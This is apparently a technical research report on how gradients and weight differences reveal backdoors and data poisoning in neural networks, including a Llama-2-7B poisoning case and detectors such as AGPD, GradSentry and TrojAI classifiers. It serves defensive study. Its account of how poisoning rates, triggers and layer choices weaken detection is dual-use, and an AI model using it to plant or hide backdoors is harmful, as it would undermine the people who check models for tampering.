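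$$g(\theta_t) - g'(\theta'_t) = \big[g(\theta_t) - g(\theta'_t)\big] + \big[g(\theta'_t) - g'(\theta'_t)\big].$$

The second bracket is the gap between two labellings at the same weights. The first compares two sets of weights under the same labels. To control it, assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\beta$ times that distance. If the same-weights gap never exceeds $\Gamma$, then

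$$\delta_{t+1} \le (1+\eta\beta)\,\delta_t + \eta\Gamma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_t \le \frac{\Gamma}{\beta}\Big[(1+\eta\beta)^t - 1\Big].$$

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used a recursion of this kind for datasets that differ in one example. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough, the factor $1+\eta\beta$ drops to 1 and the distance grows at most linearly with the number of steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so only the much looser general bound applies. With $\eta\beta = 0.01$, it is about 2,100 times the convex bound after 1,000 steps. A ReLU network does not strictly meet the Lipschitz assumption either, because its gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off.

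The bound limits the distance between two networks, but it cannot be used to rank several networks by their distance from the clean one. If the bound is 6 for the trojaned network and 3 for the defence-augmented network, the trojaned network could still be closer to the clean one, with actual distances of 1 and 2 respectively.

Poisoned data may also change $\beta$ itself. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that the gradient on a poisoned example changes a lot during training, because it shrinks as the network learns the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which tests many attacks and defences under common settings, found mixed evidence for this. It estimated the curvature of the loss at the end of training, which determines $\beta$ locally. The curvature on poisoned images was high for BadNets and was sometimes very high for triggers that vary from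 image to image. For several triggers that are the same on every image, it was lower than on clean images.

Real training runs drift apart, but not at the exponential rate the bound allows. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of networks that were identical except for one small disturbance to the weights. Early in training, changing a single weight could send the two copies to different solutions, separated by a barrier of higher loss. The distance between their weights did not grow exponentially and did not always predict the height of that barrier. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used an even smaller disturbance, of size $10^{-7}$. In the image classifier VGG-16, it led to clearly different predictions if it came before about step 2,500, but had little effect later. *Stability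 and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) proves that, for some simple non-convex problems, replacing one training example changes the result of gradient descent by an amount that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

Relabelling hundreds of images is a much larger disturbance than any of these, so some of the distance between a clean network and a backdoored one is probably ordinary drift. Training a second clean network from almost the same starting weights would show roughly how much.

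### An exact answer for a linearised network

Trained weights can be compared exactly in a linearised network, which replaces the scores with their first-order approximation around the starting weights:

$$z(x) = z_0(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ keeps its starting value throughout training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that real networks follow this approximation more closely as their hidden layers get wider, provided the learning rate is small enough. They also derived the weights that a linearised network reaches under squared loss. Stack the Jacobians of all the training inputs into one matrix $J$, the labels into $y$ and the starting scores into $z_0$, and let $K = JJ^{\top}$ be the kernel matrix. If $K$ has an inverse, training ends at

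$$\theta_\infty = \theta_0 + J^{\top} K^{-1} (y - z_0).$$

Now train from the same start with labels $y'$ and subtract. The starting scores cancel, and the trained weights differ by $J^{\top}K^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta = y - y'$. The squared distance between the two networks is therefore

$$\Delta^{\top} K^{-1} \Delta.$$

The squared gap between their first gradients, summed over the inputs, is $\Delta^{\top} K \Delta$, so the first gradient depends on the kernel $K$, while the trained weights depend on its inverse.

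A two-input example, made up for this report to illustrate the formula, shows how much this matters. It has one trigger input and one near-trigger input, and the network outputs a single score, with label 1 for the target class and 0 for the correct class. The kernel value is 1 for each input with itself and 0.9 between the two. Switching from clean to trojaned labels changes both labels, while switching to augmented labels instead changes only the trigger input's label.

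| Compared with clean | Label change | Squared first-gradient gap | Squared trained-weight gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | (1, 1) | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| Augmented | (1, 0) | 1 | 5.26 |

At the first step, the augmented gradient is closer to the clean gradient than the trojaned gradient is, but after training, the trojaned network is closer to the clean network than the augmented network is.

This happens because the network's Jacobians for the two inputs point in nearly the same direction. A small change to the weights can therefore raise both scores together. Raising one score while leaving the other at zero takes a large change, because the weights have to move a long way along the small difference between the Jacobians. The kernel's eigenvalues are 1.9 for moving the scores together and 0.1 for moving them apart, and a larger eigenvalue means that the weights move less for the same change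 in scores. The trojaned labels only require moving the scores together, while the augmented labels also require moving them apart.

The reversal appears only after some training. Lee and colleagues' formula also covers unfinished training, and the next table applies it to the same example. Training time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Training time | Squared distance, clean to trojaned | Squared distance, clean to augmented |
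|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.26 |
| 50 | 1.05 | 5.20 |

The two distances are equal just after time 5. If all scores start at zero, the augmented network at that time gives the trigger input a score of about 0.70 and the near-trigger input about 0.30. Stopping training before then preserves the order of the first gradients. Strong weight decay also preserves this order, because it penalizes the long move that separates the inputs.

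With a general kernel value $k$ between the two inputs, the squared trained-weight gaps are $2/(1+k)$ and $1/(1-k^2)$, so the augmented network is farther from the clean one whenever $k$ is between 0.5 and 1. The repaired theorem of the previous section requires trigger and near-trigger inputs with nearly identical Jacobians. A closer match makes its claim about gradients safer but also strengthens the reversal in the trained weights. The reversal disappears only if the match is perfect. The kernel then has no inverse, and the augmented network outputs 0.5 for both inputs because it cannot give them different scores. The squared distances become 1 and 0.25, in the same order as the gradients.

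Ordinary inputs also affect the trained weights, even though their labels never change. Suppose the training set includes one ordinary input whose kernel value with each of the other two inputs is 0.5. The first-gradient gaps are still 3.8 and 1, but the trained-weight gaps rise to 1.43 and 5.36. Training has to leave the ordinary input's score unchanged, so it can use only the part of each Jacobian that the ordinary input's Jacobian does not share.

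The split between layers can also change during training. Suppose the kernel is the sum of contributions from two layers. The first layer contributes 0.5 for every pair of inputs, while the second contributes 0.5 for an input with itself and 0.4 for two different inputs. In the clean–augmented comparison, the first-gradient gap is the same size in both layers, but after training the second layer accounts for 97% of the squared weight difference because only that layer can separate the inputs.

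### When linearisation is a poor guide

Linearisation works best for very wide networks, but there it is biased towards the first and last layers, which seem to have learned more than the middle layers whatever the training data contain. Lee and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and in inverse proportion to the width itself in the middle layers.

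In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training. Zhou and colleagues tracked it in VGG-16 and ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. It changed greatly at first, then kept changing within a narrow range of directions. The turning point came around step 2,500 in VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 in ResNet-20. At the common batch size of 128, VGG-16 would reach that point after a little over six passes through the data, and many networks learn a backdoor sooner than that. A kernel computed at the random starting weights may therefore be out of date by the time the backdoor forms.

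Hayase and Oh saw the practical effect when they used kernels to predict how a real network would respond to poisoned data. Results from the kernel of a trained clean network carried over to the real network far better than those from the kernel of a randomly initialized network or an infinitely wide one.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small model in which the linear estimate greatly understates the backdoor. The model is a linear classifier plus one neuron that responds to the square of the input along a single direction. If that direction is random and the input has many dimensions, the neuron hardly responds to the trigger, and the trigger's effect on the score grows with the square of the trigger's strength. If the direction adapts to the trigger, the effect grows with the fourth power of that strength. In a simulation modelled on two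 handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger worked 15% of the time in the linear version and 97% in the adapted one.

Their exact results assume the neuron is perfectly aligned with the trigger. When they trained the direction by gradient descent, it reached 60% to 95% of the maximum alignment. The neuron's contribution is exactly zero without poison, so an analysis that freezes the features at the start of training could miss the part of the network that becomes the detector.

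Linearised calculations are therefore more reliable for fine-tuning a trained network than for training from scratch. Even in fine-tuning, they may miss a backdoor that depends on a new feature.

### Comparing with a real clean set

A real clean set has no trigger inputs, so the difference between the clean and trojaned gradients is just the gradient on the poisoned examples. This gradient shrinks as the network learns the target label. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the weights at which the gradients are computed.

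The next table gives the length of the output error vector, prediction minus label, for a task with ten classes. It assumes an untrained network gives every class a probability of 10%, while a trained one gives its chosen class 99% and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other nine. The last column gives the label difference that the idealised clean set would produce.

| Weights | Trigger input labelled as target | Ordinary input | Idealised label difference |
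|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Trained clean network | 1.41 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| Trained backdoored network | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

At random initialization, the network is equally wrong on every example, so the size of the error does not distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. However, all poisoned examples have the same error, whatever their source class, because the network has not yet learned to predict that class. The conflict between source classes that made Theorem 4 fail is therefore absent at the output.

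The comparison is clearest in a trained clean network. If the network ignores the yellow square, it still predicts "stop" for a stop sign with the square on it, so its prediction can replace the missing correct label. The comparison then gives almost exactly $G_T + G_A$, the idealised result, without any correctly labelled trigger inputs. In a trained backdoored network, the same comparison gives almost zero, even though the idealised gap at the output is as large as ever.

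In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) followed a network from the second row of the table to the third. (Their "gradient shaping" is a defence that limits and blurs each example's gradient, and is unrelated to the paper by Zhu and colleagues.) They trained a network with two hidden layers on small pictures of clothing. They then added copies of 1% of the images, each with a white square in the corner and the label "coat", and trained the network for 20 more epochs. In the early epochs, the average gradient on the poisoned images differed greatly in length from the gradient on the clean ones. By the end, the ratio of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them had both moved towards zero.

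A cosine near zero means that the two gradients no longer oppose each other. When Hong and colleagues used poison without a separate trigger, blending pictures of coats into pictures of dresses and keeping the label "dress", the cosine was negative and moved towards −1 as the blending got stronger. Unlike a blended picture, a trigger lets the network fit both groups of labels at once.

*BackdoorBench* extends these measurements to networks trained from scratch, using a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a trigger pattern blended into the whole image. The gradients on poisoned images were much larger than those on clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested, especially in early epochs. They were also more similar to one another, as expected when every poisoned image has the same label. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the individual gradients on poisoned images were still large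 but too few to dominate the updates.

Prediction errors alone probably do not explain the size of these gradients. In many of the same experiments, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, so the errors on poisoned images should have been shrinking. Either the poisoned images have larger Jacobians, or their gradients cancel less when averaged. Neither Hong and colleagues' experiment nor this one measures the layers separately.

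### How quickly networks learn the poison

The gradient on the poisoned examples can fade within a few epochs. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, testing nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster when the attack was stronger or the share of poisoned images was larger.

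The linearised network can explain this, because it learns each eigenvector of the kernel at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Suppose 100 poisoned inputs have kernel values of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with one another, because they share a trigger. Raising the target score on all of them together then has an eigenvalue of $1 + 99 \times 0.5 = 50.5$. An unrelated example has an eigenvalue of 1, so the network learns the shared pattern about 50 times faster. Doubling the number of poisoned inputs roughly doubles this speed.

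Other kernel analyses also find that similarity matters. For a kernel model, Hayase and Oh derived how adding one poisoned example changes the prediction on a test input containing the trigger. The change is proportional to the clean model's error on the poisoned example, and it also depends on how similar the two inputs are after subtracting what the clean data already account for. *AEVA* (2021), a paper on detecting backdoors, studies a model that predicts by averaging the labels of similar training images. With enough poison, the expected change needed to push an image into the target class is confined to the area of the trigger. Its kernel compares images directly, so the result gives no information about layers. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measures how quickly models learn a backdoor by introducing the poison gradually and recording how the loss on it falls. With some training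 settings, the models learned the clean task well but the backdoor slowly.

*BackdoorBench* later confirmed the early drop in loss in most cases, but for BadNets the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the backdoor eventually worked well. The likely cause is data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, which can damage a small patch. Li and colleagues trained without augmentation, which may be why BadNets showed the early drop in their experiments.

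The drop in average loss also does not identify individual poisoned images. Li and colleagues warned that some poisoned images keep a high loss and that many clean images have a low one by about epoch 20. For a clean-label attack in *BackdoorBench*, the 500 images ranked most suspicious by this test were all poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate but all clean at 5%. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, saw a similar overlap with false labels and concluded that no fixed threshold can separate the two groups precisely. They separated the groups better with a loss proportional to one minus the probability of the given label, which is the size of that class's output error term. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several newer defences that still start from the early drop and refine the split in stages.

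Because of this timing, gradients on a real poisoned dataset are most informative about a backdoor's location during the first few epochs. Someone who receives only the finished weights has missed that period and would need correctly labelled trigger inputs to make the gradient large again.

### The smallest change each layer needs

A different approach is to ask how far a layer's weights would have to move to produce a given change in the output. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, answered this exactly for one layer at a time, with all the other layers fixed. Let $a$ be the activations entering the layer for one input, and let $r$ be the change in the layer's weighted inputs that would produce the desired scores. The smallest weight change that achieves this is

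$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{with length} \qquad \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}.$$

A layer therefore needs only a small change if its incoming activations are large and the later layers amplify its output. For several inputs, $r$ becomes a matrix with one column per input, and a column of zeros marks an input whose scores must stay the same. The required change can then be very large if the inputs whose scores must change have almost the same activations as those whose scores must not. The augmented labels required a large weight change in the linearised network for the same reason.

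Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorted points on a plane into four classes. The formula predicted that, to change the class of one point, the layers would have to move by at least 0.421, 0.198, 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105, from first to last. They then trained one layer at a time to change the point's class while penalising large movements. The class changed only when the layer moved by more than the predicted minimum.

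In a ten-layer network without activation functions, the first layer again needed the largest change, but from the second layer onwards the required change grew with depth before falling at the last layer. When several layers could change together, the total change was smaller.

The exact formula works only if the later layers can be run backwards, at least locally, from scores to activations. ReLU and pooling layers discard information, so Evans and Tanner use a first-order approximation for large models. Under this approximation, later layers in the language model Phi-2 needed smaller changes than earlier ones.

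In the first-order version, removing a backdoor on one input means reducing the target's margin to zero. The size of the smallest change to a layer that does this is the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient in that layer. In the toy network, the margin is 1.2 and the gradient's length, excluding biases, is 1.81 in the first layer and 3.16 in the last, so the first layer needs a change of 0.66 and the last needs 0.38.

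So the layer with the larger gradient needs the smaller weight change. An inspector who looks for the largest gradient and one who looks for the largest weight difference could pick different layers in the same network. The minimum weight change also does not show where training put the backdoor, because ordinary training changes all the layers at once and does not select for the layer that needs the smallest change.

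### Networks with different starting weights

The calculations in this section assume that the compared networks started from the same weights. Separately initialised networks may have equivalent neurons in different positions, so comparing them weight by weight can show large but meaningless differences. In the toy network, swapping the two hidden neurons moves the weights by a distance of 3.67 without changing any output, while the gradient step that raised the probability of "stop" from 0.21 to 0.39 moved the weights by only 0.27. A hidden layer with 512 neurons has about $10^{1166}$ equivalent orderings, so two separately initialised networks will almost never arrive at the same one.

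Researchers can reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before comparing them. Kwok and colleagues did this, and also compared the networks' internal activations in a way that does not depend on neuron order. Matching cannot remove real differences, though, and two networks may solve the same task with different features.

Starting two networks from the same weights makes them easier to compare, but changing a single weight early in training can still lead them to different solutions. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Stability varied between tasks, and more pre-training reduced it for some language models. Comparing weights one by one is therefore most reasonable when the clean and backdoored networks are both fine-tuned briefly from the same pre-trained model, with the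 training images in the same order.

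## Gradients measured layer by layer in backdoored models

Someone inspecting a network for a backdoor often has no clean version to compare it with. Several research groups have therefore measured gradients within a single network to see whether some layers or neurons react differently to poisoned inputs. Their results are easy to misread because "the gradient" can mean four different quantities.

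### Four quantities with one name

| Derivative of | With respect to | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A layer's weights | Weights that a training step on this input would change |
| Loss | A neuron's weighted input (the error term) | Neurons whose input affects the loss |
| Class score | A layer's activations (the activation gradient) | Activations on which the class's score depends |
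| Loss or class score | The network's input | Pixels or words, but not layers |

The loss derivatives all contain the prediction error, and the class-score derivatives do not. By the chain rule, the two are related by

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a^{[l]}} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, \frac{\partial z^{[L]}_c}{\partial a^{[l]}}.$$

As the network fits the poisoned examples, the bracketed terms and the loss gradient shrink, but the derivatives of the class scores can stay as large as before.

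In the toy network, when the stop sign with the patch is labeled "speed limit", the patch neuron's error term is −0.29, and the derivative of the speed-limit score with respect to the neuron's activation is 1.0. Raising the weight between the neuron and the score from 1.0 to 4.0 strengthens the backdoor. The speed-limit probability rises from 0.69 to 0.999 and the score derivative grows to 4.0, but the error term shrinks to −0.004. Someone who measured only the loss gradient would conclude that the neuron had almost stopped mattering. With the correct label, "stop", the error term at the higher weight would be 4.0, the same as the score derivative.

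### Input gradients find the trigger, not the layer

Early work used the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels. *Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) computed it for all the CIFAR-10 training images with a given label, then extracted the direction in which these gradients varied most. For the target class, this direction looked like the trigger, and poisoned images had a much larger component along it than clean ones. In 18 experiments, half with a faint picture laid over the whole image and half with one altered pixel, the method caught between 84% and 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most about 3% of the clean ones.

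The signal was stronger when Chan and Ong computed the loss with the source class as the label than with the target class. They suggest that the gradient concentrates on the trigger because the trigger is what separates the source class from the target for these images. Prediction error probably also contributes, unless they first scaled all the gradients to the same length, because the error is near zero for the target label and near one for the source label. But any other wrong label would also give an error near one, and the source class still produced the strongest signal. Their explanation accounts for this better than prediction error does.

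*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) also looks for the pixels that dominate the input gradient, but differentiates the class score instead of the softmax probability to avoid numerical problems. For language models, *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) scores each token by combining gradients with attention. In a film review, the meaningless trigger "tq" scored far higher than any other token. These methods can show what the trigger looks like, but not how much each layer contributes to its effect.

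### How AGPD uses activation gradients

The most detailed layer-by-layer measurements come from AGPD, a method for finding poisoned training images that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. AGPD starts by training a backdoored network on the suspect data. It also needs at least one image per class that is known to be clean.

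In a convolutional layer, the activations form $C$ channels, each a grid of $H \times W$ positions. For an image $x$ with label $y$, AGPD differentiates the score of class $y$ with respect to these activations and averages over positions:

$$g^{(l)}(x, y) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h^{(l)}_{:,u,v}}.$$

The result is one number per channel. It does not include the prediction error, so it does not shrink as the network fits the poisoned data. Averaging also discards most of the information about the trigger's location in the image.

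AGPD then takes one class at a time and measures the angle between each image's gradient and that of a clean reference image $x_0$. The target class contains both genuine members and poisoned images from other classes. Yuan and colleagues expected the network to process the two groups differently even though it gives them the same label, and found that their gradients formed separate clusters.

To measure the spread, AGPD finds the image $x_{\text{far}}$ whose gradient makes the largest angle with the reference. The dispersion score of a class with $n$ images is

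$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac1n \sum_i \big(\cos(g_i, g_0) - \cos(g_i, g_{\text{far}})\big)^2},$$

which lies between 0 and 2. If every gradient is within 10 degrees of the reference, the score is below 0.05. If half the gradients point along the reference and half are at right angles to it, the score is 1.

The score is also 1 if a single gradient is at right angles to the reference and all the others point along it. This makes AGPD sensitive to small amounts of poison, but one strange clean image could also raise the score. The 2025 paper describes a variant that averages over several of the farthest images, which should reduce this risk.

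The next step selects a layer. Within each layer, AGPD converts the dispersion score of class $k$ into a robust Z-score,

$$z_k = \frac{\rho_k - \text{median}(\rho)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the classes' scores from their median. It keeps the layer containing the largest Z-score of all and flags any class there whose Z-score is at least $e^2$, about 7.4. This fails for an all-to-all backdoor, where no class stands out. In that case, AGPD flags classes with a dispersion score above 0.3.

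Finally, AGPD filters the images in the flagged class. Each image gets a closeness score,

$$s_i = \frac{1 - \cos(g_i, g_{\text{far}})}{\big(1 - \cos(g_i, g_{\text{far}})\big) + \big(1 - \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)},$$

which is 0 if its gradient points the same way as the farthest one and 1 if it points the same way as the reference. AGPD removes images scoring below 0.05, finds the new farthest image and repeats until the class is empty. It then looks back for the stretch of rounds in which the distribution of scores changed least. By that point most of the poison has gone and the clean images have not yet started to go, so AGPD discards only what it had removed by then.

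### Detection results and the layer pattern

Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks, including fixed patches, faint blended patterns, triggers that differ from image to image and two clean-label attacks. Poisoned images made up 10% of the training data, or 5% for the clean-label attacks. The table gives averages over the attacks tested on each dataset. The CIFAR-10 average includes two all-to-all versions.

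| Dataset | Attacks | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 96.66% | 0.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.92% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 3 | 98.20% | 0.35% |
| Textures | 5 | 99.61% | 1.43% |
| German traffic signs | 5 | 93.78% | 0.20% |

SCAn, which separates images by their activations instead of their gradients, had the second-best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. It caught 72.82% of the poisoned images on average, but none in one clean-label attack and both all-to-all attacks. On the other nine attacks, it caught 97.1%, slightly more than AGPD's 96.1%. So activation gradients were much more reliable across kinds of attack, but they added little where the activations separated the poisoned images.

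AGPD's results also varied with the architecture. The figures above come mostly from PreActResNet-18. On VGG-19, AGPD still caught 96.46% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but for the BadNets patch it wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean images, or about 3,100.

*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* reports that many detectors of poisoned samples become much less effective when the backdoor is weak, either because the trigger is faint or because few samples are poisoned. AGPD still caught around 90% of poisoned images under most attacks when only 0.5% of the images were poisoned.

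In an earlier version of the AGPD paper, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) averaged the target class's Z-score over several backdoored PreActResNet-18 networks and found that it tended to be higher in the later intermediate convolutional layers. They also computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how cleanly two groups separate. At the best layer for each of four attacks, the scores were 0.61 to 0.70 for activation gradients and 0.47 to 0.53 for activations.

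The activation gradient at layer $l$ is a product of the weights and activation slopes of all the layers after $l$. The weights are the same for every image, so in a ReLU network two images with the same label can have different gradients at layer $l$ only if they activate different neurons in later layers. A difference in gradients at layer $l$ therefore does not show that the backdoor is stored at that layer.

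The toy network shows the effect when the patched stop sign is compared with a genuine speed-limit sign, which weakly activates the shape neuron and leaves the patch neuron off. The gradient of the speed-limit score with respect to the input is $(0.2, 0)$ for the genuine sign and $(0.2, 2)$ for the patched one, an angle of 84 degrees. With respect to the hidden activations, both gradients are $(0.2, 1)$, so the angle is zero. The neuron that detects the patch is in the hidden layer, but the gradients differ only at the layer before it. For the same reason, AGPD can never separate images by their penultimate features. The gradient there is the class's row of last-layer weights for every image, even if the backdoor has strongly altered that row.

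The Z-score also depends on how closely the clean classes agree. If the target's dispersion score is 0.5 in a layer where the median is 0.1 and the MAD is 0.01, its Z-score is 27. If it scores 0.9 in another layer, where the median is 0.2 and the MAD is 0.05, its Z-score is only 9.4. AGPD would choose the layer with the higher Z-score, although the target class is more dispersed in the other. Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients from unrelated images agree more near the output, at least in untrained networks. If this also holds after training, the clean classes would be more uniform in later layers, and the target would stand out more there even if the backdoor affected all the layers equally.

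### A layer can separate poison before the model learns it

An experiment on language models illustrates the difference between reading a signal and storing a backdoor. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filtered poisoned examples out of question-answering data for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 transformer blocks. The poisoned answers contained an added invitation to click on a link.

GradSentry computes the weight gradient of one example for one weight matrix and finds its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along different perpendicular directions. It divides them by their sum, treats the results as probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_{16}$, and computes

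$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j.$$

This entropy is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant does not change the entropy. Poisoned examples generally had higher entropy than clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared different weight matrices by F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. With the best possible threshold, the F1 score was 99.9% for both the output layer and the best matrix in the last block, 95.4% for the best matrix in a middle block, and 54.3% for the best matrix in the first block. Flagging every example would have scored 18.2%.

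Zhao and colleagues filter the data before fine-tuning, so the model has not yet learned the backdoor and no layer can be storing it. The signal is still clearest near the output, which resembles the AGPD pattern. The output layer separates the examples well because its gradient responds directly to an unusual answer.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to poisoned examples having to teach both the ordinary task and the association between trigger and response. A simpler explanation may be that the entropy partly measures the length of the answer. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict, $\sum_t (p_t - y_t)\, h_t^\top$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state at that position. If the loss covers only the answer, a one-word answer can give the gradient only a few directions, and adding a sentence about a link gives it more. An attack that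 replaced one short answer with another would test this explanation.

### Weight gradients in the TrojAI programme

In the TrojAI programme, a team from SRI International used weight gradients to classify whole models as clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues describe how the team ran triggered inputs through each model and computed the gradient of every layer's weights. The team summarised each layer's gradient with 100-bin histograms of values and eigenvalues, then trained a neural network to classify models from these histograms.

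The table compares this approach with the same team's analyses of raw weights. Each figure is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| TrojAI round | Raw weights, histograms | Raw weights, learned features | Weight gradients, histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | – | 0.90 |
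| Malware detection, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | – | 0.51 |

Gradients clearly helped in the first two rounds, but the comparison with raw weights also depends on how well a team uses those weights. Another team computed simple statistics from the raw weights, such as means, norms and eigenvalues, and reached 0.99 on malware detection and 0.75 on object detection. It did better than the gradient classifier in both rounds without needing any triggered inputs.

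On object detection, the gradient classifier did no better than chance. Its cross-entropy loss was 0.76, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored. Reese and colleagues suggest that the triggered inputs may not have activated the backdoors, or that the round's varied triggers left no consistent pattern in the gradients. The SRI team did better, with an AUC of 0.76, using a classifier based on which objects each model mistook for which others on triggered inputs. If both classifiers used the same inputs, those inputs contained some useful information, which makes the second explanation more likely.

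None of these gradient results identifies which layer stores the backdoor. The SRI team designed its classifier to ignore the order of a model's layer histograms so that it would work on unfamiliar architectures.

### Larger gradients in backdoor neurons

Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained networks to recognise short spoken commands, with 10% of the recordings poisoned. They then set each neuron's weights to zero in turn and measured the change in loss on clean recordings with correct labels and on triggered recordings with the target label.

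The researchers grouped neurons by which loss rises when a neuron is removed. Removing a "clean" neuron raises only the clean loss, a "backdoored" neuron only the backdoor loss, a "hybrid" neuron both, and a "redundant" neuron neither. They then measured each group's gradients on 50 clean recordings in a ResNet, for two attacks. On most recordings, backdoored and hybrid neurons had larger gradients than clean neurons.

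This could help a defender who doesn't have the trigger. But for backdoored neurons, part of the result follows from how the neurons were sorted. Removing a backdoored neuron lowers the clean loss or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the clean loss is bowl-shaped as a neuron's weights shrink to zero. If the loss is lower at zero, the neuron's current weights are not at the bottom of the bowl, so its clean gradient cannot be zero. A clean neuron's weights can already be at the bottom. This argument does not explain why hybrid neurons also have larger gradients, since removing them raises the clean loss.

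The team used the finding to repair networks, fine-tuning them on 5% of the clean training data with a penalty on the length of the gradient:

$$\ell_{\text{repair}} = \ell + \lambda\, \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell \rVert.$$

For the ResNet on ten commands, the average attack success rate over five attacks fell from 91.72% to 9.73%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.54% to 90.40%. For a small convolutional network, the attack success rate fell only from 99.62% to 32.17%, and clean accuracy fell by ten percentage points. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues compared the method with fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean data before fine-tuning. That comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of fine-tuning on clean recordings. The penalty also applies to the length of the whole gradient, so its success is only indirect evidence that the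 high-gradient neurons carried the backdoor.

### Comparing gradient sizes fairly

One layer can have a longer weight gradient than another simply because it has more weights, whether or not it stores a backdoor. If every weight has a derivative of 0.001, the gradient's length is 1 in a layer with a million weights and 0.1 in a layer with ten thousand. Dividing the length by the square root of the number of weights removes this effect.

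The scale of the weights is harder to deal with. As the first section showed, halving the weight into the toy network's patch neuron and doubling the weights out of it changes the gradients but not the outputs. Multiplying each weight by its derivative gives a better measure, because this kind of rescaling divides the derivative by the same factor that it multiplies the weight by. The table applies both measures to the patched stop sign with the label "stop".

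| Measure | First layer | Last layer | First layer, rescaled | Last layer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.38 | 2.36 | 2.22 | 1.49 |
| Sum of \|weight × derivative\| | 2.08 | 2.36 | 2.08 | 2.36 |

Rescaling reverses the ranking of the layers by gradient length but does not change the products. Taking the products' absolute values before summing is essential because, in a ReLU network without biases, the signed products sum to the same total for every layer, here 0.75.

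Normalisation layers cause a similar problem. If batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights does not change the network's output, but it halves the layer's gradient. Weight decay can therefore make a layer's gradient larger by shrinking its weights. Gradient scores for attention heads and the neuron gradient norms that some defences measure during unlearning can also depend on scale.

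Even a scale-free measure needs a baseline, because layers differ in clean networks too. An inspector can divide the result for trigger inputs by the result for ordinary inputs in the same layer, at the same weights. For loss gradients, both groups should have correct labels, or the ratio will mostly reflect how well the network has fitted the poisoned data. The inspector can then compute the same ratio in clean networks with the same architecture and training, and a layer is unusual if its ratio is well outside their range. It also helps to report both the average length of the individual gradients and the length of their average, because the gradients of poisoned examples may cancel less when averaged.

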